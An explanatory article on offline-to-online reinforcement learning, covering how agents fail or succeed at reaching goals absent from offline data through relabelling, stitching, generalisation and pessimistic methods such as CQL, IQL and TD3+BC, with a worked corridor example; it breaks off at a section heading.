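# Goals absent from offline data: what offline-to-online reinforcement learning transfers, and when it fails to find new rewards

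## What does it mean for a goal to be absent from offline data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, learns how to act from numerical rewards, without being told the correct action. The agent tries something, receives a reward (which may be zero), and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring in more reward. The reward also defines the agent's goal, because nothing else in the set-up marks one outcome as better than another.

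Many researchers now train agents in two stages, an approach called offline-to-online reinforcement learning. The agent first learns from a fixed set of past experience, the offline data, without acting. It then continues to learn from its own actions in the environment. The offline data covers only the behavior that was recorded. If that behavior never reached the largest reward in the environment, the agent enters the second stage already skilled at collecting a smaller one, and it may or may not find the larger one. A dataset can lack a goal in more than one way, and the agent's chances of finding the goal depend partly on how it is missing.

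### A corridor with two ends

Suppose an agent starts at cell 0 in a corridor of cells numbered from −3 to +10 and moves one cell at a time. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching cell −3, at the left end, and 10 for reaching cell +10, at the right end. Every other step gives no reward. The attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches either end.

The state describes the agent's present situation, which here is just the number of its cell. The action is the choice it makes there, left or right. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) gives the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a rule for which state follows which, a rule for where episodes start, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor.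 "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy is a way of acting. Formally it gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). "Always go left" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in every cell. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole episode, and the standard choice is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

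Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In the corridor γ is 0.95, so each step of delay reduces a reward's remaining value by five per cent.

Going straight left earns a reward of 1 on the third step, for a return of 0.95² = 0.90. Going straight right earns a reward of 10 on the tenth step, for a return of 10 × 0.95⁹ = 6.30. The return from going right is about seven times as large, and it remains larger for any γ above roughly 0.72. Even an agent at −2, one step from the left end, gets a higher return by walking twelve steps to +10 (5.69) than by stepping left (1).

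The Q-value puts the same arithmetic at the level of a single choice. It is the discounted sum of future rewards that an agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and in practice the agent has to estimate it. The number depends on what the agent does next. Stepping left from cell 0 has a Q-value of 0.90 if the agent then carries on left, but 5.69 if it turns round at −1 and heads for the right end. Q-values also obey a simple recursion. In a world without chance events it reads

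Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there. Value therefore travels backwards from the reward. The last step into the left end is worth 1, the step before it 0.95, and the step before that 0.90.

### Learning from records, then by acting

Offline data are recorded steps, each with a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The behaviour policy is the way of acting, human or machine, that produced them. In the corridor, the behaviour policy went straight left 100 times, and the whole dataset fits in three rows.

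| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Times recorded | Value if the agent keeps going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | −1 | 0 | 100 | 0.90 |
| −1 | left | −2 | 0 | 100 | 0.95 |
| −2 | left | −3 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 |

The 300 records include only three distinct ones. The agent can act in twelve cells and has two actions in each, so there are 24 state-action pairs, and the data cover three of them. Another thousand trajectories from the same behaviour policy would add no new pairs. The backward recursion works on these records, but it has no data to start from for a step to the right.

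Agents are trained on a fixed record because they often cannot learn by trying things themselves. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and would not allow a half-trained one, so the treatment histories of earlier patients may be the only data available. Dialogue systems have a milder form of the problem, because every practice conversation takes up a real person's time, while records of human operators accumulate anyway. Robots can practise, but learning each skill well enough to use it in many different homes would take an enormous amount of practice.

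Online fine-tuning, the second stage, lets the agent correct and improve what it learned from the offline data. Prudencio and colleagues point out that a policy learned offline is likely to be safer and cheaper to run in the real environment than a random one. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a circular problem for an agent starting from scratch, which needs a sensible policy to collect useful data and useful data to learn a sensible policy. They think the offline stage should break this circle by placing the agent where it is likely to gather useful trajectories. They illustrate their method on a four-by-four grid, similar to the corridor, with one good ending, one bad ending and several hazardous cells, and they deliberately choose data that are misleading about the values.

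But if the policy decides what the agent experiences next, as they argue, then a policy copied from the corridor data walks left and gathers more experience of walking left. Pretraining solves the beginner's problem when the offline data leads towards the reward that matters, but can make it worse when the data leads somewhere else.

The practice has moved well beyond toy environments. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) starts from a pretrained policy such as a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model first learns by imitating a varied dataset and is then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Results remain uneven, and Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) report in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that a fine-tuning choice that works well in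 one setting can fail outright in another.

An ordinary policy is trained for one reward, whereas a goal-conditioned policy, written π(a|s, g), takes the goal g as an extra input, so one network can pursue different goals. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such policies, defines the training objective without any task reward. The policy must learn to reach any state in the dataset from any other in as few steps as possible. The agent is rewarded only when it is at g, and reward at step t is weighted by γᵗ, so reaching g sooner earns more.

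Offline goal-conditioned RL is appealing because its trajectories need only states and actions, with no reward labels, and mediocre, varied recordings cost much less than expert ones. Park and colleagues compare this with language models, which learn from raw text and later serve many purposes. At test time, the evaluator gives the agent a state as its goal g and ends the episode when the agent reaches it. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser test, in which the agent scores 1 whenever the relevant part of the state is within a small distance of the goal.

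### Three ways for a goal to be missing

The first kind is a told goal, where a person tells the agent what to aim for but the data contain no attempt at it. Levine and colleagues imagine a home cooking robot with experience of making one soup from onions and meat and another from carrots and cucumbers. Someone now wants a soup made from onions and carrots. No recorded episode ends in that soup, but the data cover its parts, so a method that can join pieces of separate trajectories, which the field calls stitching, could plausibly produce it. In Park and colleagues' benchmark, which also requires stitching, a robot arm may have to move two objects one after the other when no recorded episode moves more than one.

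Other goals that the agent is told to reach lie further from the data. In Yang and colleagues' simplest test, an agent moves a point around a plane. The recorded trajectories and goals lie mainly along the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the evaluation goals lie all the way round that circle and a second one of radius 20. Stitching recorded trajectories together helps little with a goal at the bottom, because hardly any of them go near it. The agent has to apply a general rule, roughly "move towards the goal", where it has few or no examples.

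The soup and circle tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but the agent doesn't have to discover its goal in either. The uncertainty is in how to reach the new goal, including whether the policy can do so without further training and how well it does when experimenters deliberately remove the goal's region from the data.

Offline data may contain states, actions and next states but no rewards. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person looking for lost keys, who does not relearn the way around but goes back to remembered places and checks. Such data may come from a random policy, a human demonstrator, or an agent doing another task in the same environment. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated four-legged robot has recordings of walks between various points in a maze, with the rewards removed. It must find the one rewarded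 location by visiting the corners of the maze. The recordings contain plenty of evidence about how to reach places, but they don't indicate which place is rewarded.

A goal's reward may be unrecorded in the offline data, or the data may contain an outdated reward. For example, recordings from an earlier task may show zero reward at a location that is now rewarded, and a learner that takes those zeros at face value will estimate the location as worthless. The outdated case looks harder to notice, because a blank label at least shows that the reward is missing.

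*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) studies a related set-up, in which an agent trains offline and must then optimise a reward function it has not seen, with no additional interaction. The agent is given the new reward after training and never has to search for it, which makes it more like an agent that is told its goal. The lost-keys agent has to find the reward itself, and we still need to explain how a record of places without prizes can shorten its search.

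In the remaining case, the data include no visits to the place where the reward is. *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that has a dataset of grasping movements and has to learn to grasp and then hammer a nail. The recordings help with the grasp, but they contain no hammering movements, no record of what a nail does when something hits it, and no reward for the result. If nobody describes the task to the robot either, the nail is an undiscovered reward in the full sense, because the robot can learn of it only by acting.

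An agent that learns purely offline has almost no chance of finding a goal that is absent from its data. Levine and colleagues state that high-reward regions may be impossible to discover if the dataset contains no transitions that illustrate them. They set the matter aside "because there is nothing that we can do to address this challenge", and assume for the rest of their tutorial that the data cover the rewarding regions well enough. They add in a footnote that defining "well enough" was itself an open problem. The assumption was reasonable for a tutorial on offline methods, but it means that much of the offline literature excludes absent goals from the start.

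Online training makes it possible to find a goal absent from the offline data, because the agent can now go anywhere its actions take it. It may still not reach the goal, partly because offline methods often lower the estimated value of actions that the data do not support, a deliberate caution known as pessimism. This raises the questions of why a pretrained agent keeps to rewards it already knows, and which ways of exploring would change that. Another question is how much the data must cover, which theorists express through the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and action and how often the offline data do. It is also not obvious what the agent should keep from the offline phase if the old policy leads away from the new goal.

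The corridor is the same kind of problem as the hammer and the nail. Its data don't cover cells 1 to 10, and no instruction mentions the right end. Small changes would turn it into either of the other problems. If the agent received "+10" as an input, the right end would be a told goal, but the agent would still have no record of a step to the right. If the data included a hundred walks to +10 with the reward column left blank, the agent would have the route but no sign that it leads to a reward. Without such changes, an agent trained on the 100 trajectories begins its online phase with data that show a return of at most 0.90 from the start. Getting the return of 6.30 takes ten steps in a direction that the data don't cover.

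## If the agent is told a new goal, can it reach it without further training?

Suppose someone gives the corridor agent the input "+10" after its offline training and lets it act without further training. A goal-conditioned policy accepts any cell as a goal, so the agent will act, but whether it reaches the goal depends on how much its training method extracted from the recordings. Goal relabelling and stitching both extract more from a fixed dataset. Relabelling changes the goal attached to a recorded trajectory, and stitching joins parts of different trajectories. Where neither helps, the agent relies on its network to generalise from the goals in the data to goals that are not there.

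### Goal relabelling

Goal relabelling treats a failed attempt at one goal as an example of reaching another. If a robot arm tries to push a box to a mark on a table and leaves it ten centimetres short, the attempt earns no reward, but the recording still shows how to push the box to where it stopped. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the idea as hindsight experience replay in 2017, for agents that learn by acting.

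Yang and colleagues apply it to offline data as follows. Take the recorded step at time t, with its state s_t, its action a_t and the goal that the arm was pursuing. Pick a state s_i that the same trajectory reached at that time or later. Read off the part of that state that a goal describes, here the box's position, written φ(s_i), and make it the new goal g′. Then work out the reward again for the new goal:

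g′ = φ(s_i), r′ = r(s_t, a_t, g′), with i ≥ t

The reward is 1 if the box is within a small distance of g′ and 0 otherwise. The state and action don't change, because the box would have moved the same way under any goal.

This turns a trajectory of 50 steps into up to 1,275 pairings of a state with a later state as its goal, and each automatically comes with a correct reward. In the corridor, a three-step walk to the left gives six pairings. The step from 0 trains the agent to reach −1, −2 and −3, the step from −1 trains it to reach −2 and −3, and the step from −2 trains it to reach −3.

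The action in all six lessons is "left". No relabelled goal can be +10, because no trajectory went there. An agent that has only seen "left" will most likely go left when given +10 as its goal. Relabelling can only supply goals that the recorded behaviour reached by accident or on the way to something else.

Relabelling is also limited because a relabelled trajectory shows one way to reach a place, but not necessarily a good one. If a robot wandered for forty steps before reaching the door, the relabelled trajectory demonstrates that wandering route. Methods that copy relabelled data therefore need a way to tell better demonstrations from worse ones.

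### Stitching

Relabelling also pairs a state only with places that the same trajectory later visited. If the corridor data held walks from 0 to +5 and separate walks from +5 to +10, no relabelled example would pair 0 with the goal +10, even though the walks together cover the whole route.

An agent can find the route by learning values that pair a state from one walk with a goal from another. Let the reward for arriving at +10 be 1. The last step into +10 is worth 1, and by the backward recursion the first step right from +5 is worth 0.95⁴ = 0.81. The other set of walks ends at +5, whose value the agent now knows, so the recursion continues back along those walks and gives the first step right from 0 a value of 0.95⁹ = 0.63. This works because both sets of walks contain cell +5. If the walks that end at +5 had stopped at +4, no recorded step would link the two sets.

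Park and colleagues call this goal stitching. They distinguish it from the stitching in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which helps only when the recorded trajectories are suboptimal and the agent can combine their better parts. Goal stitching helps even if every recording comes from a perfect expert, because there are far more pairs of starting point and goal than anyone could record.

The OGBench benchmark includes mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross. In one version of the data, the robot makes long walks between random places. In the other, each trajectory covers at most four cells, and the agent has to join as many as eight of them to finish a test route. The best of the six methods tested, HIQL, has one policy that picks a nearby subgoal and another that walks to it. In the large maze, HIQL reached 91 per cent of its goals after training on long walks and 67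 per cent after training on short trajectories. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) reached 83 per cent after training on long walks but only 11 per cent after training on short trajectories.

Park and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method estimates. CRL learns the value of the behaviour in the recordings, while HIQL tries to learn the value of the best behaviour that the recordings allow. In the corridor, a walker who always stopped at +5 never got from 0 to +10, so the value of that walker's behaviour for the goal +10 is zero at cell 0, however well the data cover the route.

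Even HIQL had only 2 per cent success on short pieces in the largest maze, and the other five methods scored zero. Distance is part of the problem. Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, point out that the gap in value between a good and a bad action shrinks as the goal gets further away. With a discount factor of 0.95, a step in the wrong direction lowers the value by 0.09 when the goal is two steps away, but by only 0.0006 when it is a hundred steps away. An error in the value estimate can easily be larger than 0.0006. The paper's remedy is a single network that generates a chain of subgoals, from the furthest to the nearest, before it chooses an action.

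Pairing states with goals from other trajectories can also cause errors. If no chain of recorded steps connects the two, nothing in the data corrects a value that the network has estimated too high. Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning*, found that this overestimation makes direct cross-trajectory pairing perform worse than no such pairing. Their method, CGCIVL, adds a penalty that lowers the values of unconnected pairs.

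### False paths

Chance events can mislead an agent even when the data connect the start to the goal. One OGBench maze has two "black holes" that send a robot to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. Some recorded robots entered a black hole and happened to come out near a goal, so these trips look like shortcuts in the data.

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call such a route a path mirage in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They found that agents that plan over recorded connections repeatedly take the apparent shortcut and succeed about 33 per cent of the time, roughly the chance of drawing the right exit out of three. In one test, HIQL trained on short pieces of recorded data failed in a maze without teleporters but did better, purely by luck, when the maze had them.

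BGP builds a map of landmark states and plans a route across it, as the earlier method GAS does. BGP puts its landmarks where the recorded futures diverge most. Before it includes a landmark in a route, it checks every region that recorded trajectories went on to from there, and it drops the connection if any of those regions has no route to the goal. Replacing this rule with an ordinary weight on each connection reduced success in the teleporter maze from 91 per cent to 44.

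The table gives success rates in per cent for the four-legged robot, as Bae and colleagues report them.

| Method | Large maze, long walks | Large maze, short pieces | Largest maze, short pieces | Teleporter maze, short pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 91 | 67 | 2 | 36 |
| CGCIVL | 91 | 79 | 36 | 36 |
| GAS | 93 | 96 | 88 | 39 |
| BGP | 90 | 93 | 88 | 92 |

The BGP figures come from the best settings found in a search, which inflates them somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 92 and 39. The rise from 2 to 88 per cent in the largest maze means that the 2025 benchmark scores are a poor guide to what stitching can do now.

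In all these mazes, though, the test goals are in places the recorded robots visited. Some of OGBench's other tasks require more generalisation. In one, a robot arm must press buttons until a grid shows a given pattern of colours. A grid of 24 buttons has about 16.8 million patterns, so the data can include only a small part of them. The best method solved 95 per cent of the test patterns on a grid of nine buttons and 12 per cent on a grid of 24. Park and colleagues say that their tasks need generalisation to unseen goals only "to some degree".

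### Goals outside the recorded region

Yang and colleagues tested the opposite case in 2023, with goals in regions that few or no recorded trajectories reached and tasks that need almost no stitching. Park and colleagues describe robot-arm tasks of this kind as mostly atomic, such as a single pick-and-place. The two benchmarks therefore measure nearly separate abilities.

In the point task, the recorded goals lie on a half-circle, but the same rule is correct everywhere. The agent should move by the difference between the goal and its current position, up to one unit per step in each direction. An agent that learned to reach only the upper half would score about 0.5 on the full circle of radius 10. On the circle of radius 20, every goal is farther out than the data go.

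Yang and colleagues trained each method separately on ten clean expert trajectories, ten noisy ones and fifty noisy ones. Behaviour cloning, which learns to copy the recorded action for each state and goal, did fairly well with clean data, scoring 0.67 on the smaller circle and 0.45 on the larger. With ten noisy trajectories, it copied the noise and its scores fell to 0.29 and 0.06.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard pessimistic method, adds a training penalty that lowers the Q-values of actions that look attractive but are missing from the data. With relabelling and clean data, it scored 0.39 and 0.01 on the two circles, and its trajectories stayed in the upper half of the plane. The same learner without any pessimism scored zero on both circles, because it overestimated the values of missing actions so badly that it avoided the recorded ones.

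GOAT, the method Yang and colleagues propose, did best overall. It scored 0.86 and 0.48 with clean data, 0.94 and 0.69 with ten noisy trajectories, and 1.00 and 0.92 with fifty. It is a little surprising that noisy recordings were better than expert ones, but OGBench shows the same effect more strongly. On its simplest task, picking up a cube and placing it, success fell from 99 per cent to 6 per cent when Park and colleagues removed the random noise from the expert's actions. A perfect expert keeps to a narrow path, so the agent never sees what happens just beside it.

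GOAT copies recorded actions too, but it counts some examples more than others. Its policy maximises

w(s, a, g′) · log π(a|s, g′)

averaged over the relabelled data. The weight w depends mainly on the advantage, which is how much better the recorded action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour would have done in that state for that goal. Actions with a high advantage get exponentially more weight, and in most tasks the weakest ones get almost none by the end of training. GOAT also trains five value networks side by side and gives more weight to state–goal pairs on which they disagree, since disagreement is a sign that the data there are thin.

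### The robot benchmark

The main experiment has 26 tasks in nine groups, all with a simulated robot arm or hand. In eight of the groups, Yang and colleagues kept only the recordings that stay in one region. In one pushing group, for example, the box starts and ends on the right side of the table. For the hand, they instead set test goals at different scales. Nine tasks have goals like those in the data. In the other 17, the starting point, the goal or both differ from those in the data. The datasets range from 200 to 20,000 trajectories of 50 steps each.

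The comparison also includes implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from recorded actions and then copies the better ones, and WGCSL, the weighted copying method that GOAT builds on. The figures are average success rates in per cent, and the last two columns show the hardest unseen-goal tasks. In one, the arm has to slide an object to a far target, and in the other, the hand has to bring its fingers to far goals that are not in the data.

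| Method | Seen goals (9 tasks) | Unseen goals (17 tasks) | Sliding, far | Hand reaching, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT with expectile regression | 91.2 | 70.9 | 25.1 | 33.1 |
| GOAT | 90.3 | 67.9 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| WGCSL | 88.1 | 62.1 | 17.4 | 31.8 |
| IQL with relabelling | 89.3 | 60.0 | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| CQL with relabelling | 68.7 | 46.5 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Behaviour cloning with relabelling | 62.3 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
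| Behaviour cloning | 59.5 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Even in 2023 and with small networks, agents could often reach a new goal without further training. An agent that had only seen boxes on the right side of the table pushed one from the left side to a goal on the left about three times in four. Methods that perform almost the same on seen goals differ clearly on unseen ones. For example, IQL is within two points of the best GOAT variant on seen goals but eleven points behind on unseen ones.

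On the hardest tasks, CQL scored zero at reaching far with the hand, but it managed only 1.8 per cent on the hand's seen goals, so the zero was mostly due to a failure to learn the task at all. GOAT's drop is more informative. It went from 77 per cent to 25 on sliding (with expectile regression) and from 73 to 33 on hand reaching. Sliding may transfer poorly because the arm has to hit the object harder for a far target than it ever did in the data, whereas a box that the arm pushes all the way can be moved to a new place with the same movement.

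Yang and colleagues also added GOAT's components to behaviour cloning one at a time. Relabelling alone raised success on unseen goals only from 21.7 to 28.8 per cent. Weighting by advantage then raised it to 53.1, discarding weak examples to 62.1, and the remaining components to 70.9. The gain from each component depends on the order in which they are added, and relabelling probably helps more once the weights are there to sort good demonstrations from bad. Relabelling can also hurt. On the far hand-reaching task, the success rate of a related method called GoFAR fell from 39 to 29 per cent when relabelled goals replaced the original ones.

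Performance also depends on which relabelled goals the agent practises. Giving extra weight to goals that the trajectory reached soon afterwards helped WGCSL slightly on seen goals but lowered its performance on unseen goals by 2.6 points. GOAT's uncertainty weight does roughly the opposite, since it tends to favour pairs in which the goal is far from the state.

All of these scores come from agents that had no further training. Yang and colleagues also let pretrained agents practise on the missing goals, and most of them learned faster than an agent starting from scratch.

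### The four terms of the bound

GOAT's design comes from a theorem that limits how far an agent can fall short of an expert on test goals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

2R_max / (1 − γ)² × [imitation loss + expert estimation gap + distribution shift + √((log 2|Π| + log 1/δ) / 2m)]

where R_max is the largest reward, |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses between and m is the number of training samples.

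The imitation loss measures how badly the policy copies its training target, which is a reweighted version of the recorded behaviour, so minimising it amounts to weighted imitation learning. The expert estimation gap measures how far that target is from a true expert. This matters because a policy that copies a mediocre target perfectly is still mediocre. Yang and colleagues reduce the gap by weighting examples by advantage and discarding the poor ones. A stricter cutoff leaves better examples but fewer of them.

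Distribution shift is the difference between the state–goal pairs in training and those in the test. The test goals are not known in advance, so Yang and colleagues consider the worst case. They prove that the worst-case shift is smallest when the training pairs are spread evenly, and recommend giving rare pairs more weight, which GOAT does through its uncertainty weight. They also argue for relabelling because it adds training examples, which shrinks the square-root term in their bound.

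The theorem is more useful for its design hints than as a guarantee. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Yang and colleagues use and a maximum reward of 1, the factor in front of the bracket is 5,000, while no policy can earn a return above 50. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless the bracket is below 0.01, but the distribution shift term alone is 2 when every test pair lies outside the data, as on the left side of the table.

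Reweighting cannot fix that either, because it can make a rare goal count for more but cannot add a goal that never appears in the data. The theorem instead relies on the assumption that one expert rule is correct in both the recorded and unrecorded regions. The network must still learn that rule from examples in the recorded region alone, and the theorem does not show that it will.

### Why the results disagree about pessimism

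Yang and colleagues concluded that pessimism limits generalisation to unseen goals, and their plots of the goals CQL reached support this. Ke and colleagues improved stitching by adding a pessimistic penalty. BGP benefits from caution about routes that depend on luck, which is also a kind of pessimism. Some of the disagreement is about what the pessimism applies to. A penalty on unconnected pairs of state and goal makes sense when every test goal is somewhere in the data, because it stops the agent from relying on routes that do not exist. But a goal outside the data is unconnected to every state, so the same penalty would presumably lower its estimated value wherever the agent starts.

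GOAT is partly pessimistic. Its best version fits values with expectile regression, which weights errors in one direction more heavily than errors in the other, and the settings that worked best bias the estimates low. This added three points on unseen goals. Adding CQL's penalty to WGCSL gave no such benefit. Yang and colleagues describe their approach as optimistic about which goals to practise and pessimistic about which actions to take. Zang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sub-Optimal Trajectory Stitching*, divide optimism and pessimism in the same way and report better stitching from poor data in most of their tests.

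The amount of pessimism matters. For MSG, a method that subtracts a multiple of the disagreement between its value networks, raising the multiple from 1 to 5 helped on both seen and unseen goals. Raising it to 7 helped a little more on seen goals but cut success on unseen ones from 43 per cent to 39. But the amount cannot be the only factor. With ten clean trajectories in the point task, Yang and colleagues varied the strength of CQL's penalty from 0.01 to 5 and never got above 0.09 on the larger circle. CQL did well, however, on one group of robot tasks, in which the arm picks up an object and moves it to the other side. It scored 92 per cent on the seen goals and an average of 84 per cent on the unseen ones, where it was well ahead of IQL.

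*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) offers an explanation, arguing that the pattern of the pessimism matters more than its amount. In its experiment, a two-jointed arm has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, during training and can be anywhere on the circle during testing. Rotating the whole scene does not change the correct joint movements, so the best solution is symmetric.

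To isolate the effect of pessimism, they trained networks directly on values they had lowered by hand, either in the same way at all four positions or unevenly. They measured pessimism by the largest gap between a true value and its lowered version, in a task where the best possible return is about 1. With a gap of 1, both networks did perfectly at the training positions, but at new positions the one with even pessimism scored 0.99 and the one with uneven pessimism scored 0.68. With a gap of 10, the even version still scored 0.99, while the uneven one fell to 0.23 and no longer did well at the training positions either.

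Two theorems support this for infinitely wide networks. If the lowered values respect the symmetry, and the best action's value exceeds that of the best wrong action by a large enough margin, the agent generalises perfectly with high probability at any level of pessimism. In some cases, mildly pessimistic but asymmetric values are certain to generalise worse than very pessimistic symmetric ones.

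This fits the point task well. The penalty there follows the data, so it falls mostly on the lower half of the plane, and making it stronger or weaker leaves it just as lopsided. With fifty noisy trajectories, which spread the data more evenly, CQL reached 0.75 on the larger circle. The fit is only suggestive, though, because Weltevrede and colleagues spread their training positions evenly around the circle, while Yang and colleagues left out half of it.

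Real recordings are seldom symmetric, so Weltevrede and colleagues also tried to impose the symmetry during training. They took recordings from one shoulder position and made copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. At new positions, IQL trained on poor recordings scored 0.32 without the copies, 0.61 when the copies were added to the training data, and 0.85 when training instead penalized the policy for responding differently to a scene and its rotated copy. They tested this on only one simulated arm, and the method requires a designer who knows the symmetry beforehand.

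The corridor has this kind of symmetry. A designer who knows that the cells work the same way in both directions can reflect the recorded walks, swapping "left" for "right", so that every walk from 0 to −3 becomes a walk from 0 to +3. The agent then has its first examples of stepping right, and of doing so when the goal is a positive number. To reach +10, it must still extend what it learned in the same way that Yang and colleagues' agents did on their larger circle, and the data contain no steps beyond +3 to confirm that stepping right works there.

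## Why does a pretrained agent keep to the rewards it already knows?

When the online phase begins, the corridor agent can take any action in any cell and learn from the result. But it keeps going left, partly because offline training methods steer agents away from actions that are missing from their data. They do this because offline training tends to fail otherwise.

### Extrapolation error

Q-learning, a standard way to estimate the value of the best behaviour, puts a maximum into the backward recursion:

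Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over every action a′ in the next state, including actions that never appear there in the data. In cell −1, the corridor data contain only steps to the left, worth 0.95. A neural network outputs a value for any input, so it also gives one for stepping right in that cell. If that value is 3, the maximum is 3, and the estimate for stepping left from cell 0 rises from 0.90 to 2.85. The policy then turns back at −1, although no data support that value.

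Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The most obvious cause is missing data. Errors also arise when an action's outcome depends on chance and the data contain only a few outcomes, or when the network is accurate on common records but the new policy favours rare ones. The estimates can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum over actions selects those that are too high.

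In one experiment, two agents learned side by side to control a simulated one-legged robot, using the same algorithm and the same records. Only one of them acted, for a million steps, to produce those records. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. Another agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour, but it soon drifted to actions the expert never took and failed.

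An online agent corrects such errors by trying the overrated action and seeing what happens, which an offline agent cannot do. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the errors can even help an online agent by leading it to unfamiliar places.

They also prove that, for agents that store their values in a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the best policy for an altered world, in which every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its starting value in the table. If the corridor agent's table starts at 0, the agent walks left. If it starts at 2, the agent steps right from cell 0, which is correct only by luck, because right has a value of 2 and left only 1.9.

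### Three ways to hold an agent near its data

Some methods constrain the policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an algorithm for learning by acting, and added a behaviour-cloning term. The result, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximise

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

averaged over the recorded states s and actions a. The first part favours actions with high estimated values, and the second charges the policy for differing from the recorded action. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1, so the charge is at most 4 for each number. To keep the two parts in proportion whatever the size of the rewards, Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values.

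In the corridor, let −1 stand for left and +1 for right. The three recorded values average 0.95, so λ is about 2.6. Stepping left from cell 0 scores about 2.4, with no penalty. Stepping right incurs the full penalty of 4, so it scores higher only if the network estimates its value above roughly 2.4. The true value of walking right is 6.30, well above that, but the network cannot learn this from the data.

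TD3 also trains two value networks and uses the smaller estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this reduces overestimation before the cloning term has any effect. But when Fujimoto and Gu removed the cloning term, performance was poor except on some datasets from random behaviour, presumably because these contain many different actions.

CQL instead changes the values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-values to minimise

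α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared error in the recursion)

The part in brackets pushes down the values of actions that the policy currently favours and pushes up those of recorded actions. If the policy only does what the data do, the two cancel. For values in a table, one can solve for the result, and each update shifts the value of an action by

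−α × (π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1)

where π_β is the behaviour policy. Suppose the policy steps right half the time and the data do so 1 per cent of the time. The value of right falls by 49α, and the value of left rises by about half of α. As the recorded share shrinks towards zero, the fall grows without limit. A network's outputs cannot drop that far in practice, but when the data contain no steps to the right, nothing pushes the value back up.

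Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes the estimated gap in value between the recorded actions and the ones the policy favours larger than the true gap. They also prove that, with high probability, the final policy is not much worse than the behaviour policy. This guarantee is useful when the policy can't be tested first. But in the corridor the behaviour policy always goes left, so an agent can satisfy the guarantee while earning 0.90 forever.

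IQL avoids unseen actions altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum in the recursion with a value V(s) that the agent fits to the recorded actions alone:

- V(s) minimises the average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)
- Q(s, a) minimises the average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²
- the policy maximises the average of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) × log π(a|s)

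The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action better than V(s) counts nine times as much as a worse one. If the data contain two equally common actions worth 0 and 1, V(s) settles at 0.9, while their average is 0.5. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action.

This works well when a good action is rare but present in the data. Kostrikov and colleagues built a small U-shaped maze dataset with one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones, and IQL recovered close to the best policy. The corridor data have no such example. Each recorded cell has a single action, so V(s) equals that action's value whatever τ is. Q − V is therefore zero, every weight is exp(0) = 1, and IQL just copies the recorded actions.

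| Method | Estimated value of an action the data never contain | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Whatever the network outputs | Takes it only if the estimate outweighs the cloning charge |
| CQL | Pushed below the values of recorded actions | Avoids it because it looks worse |
| IQL | Whatever the network outputs, but training never uses it | Has no example of it to copy, so its probability shrinks |

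### The odds of finding the right end

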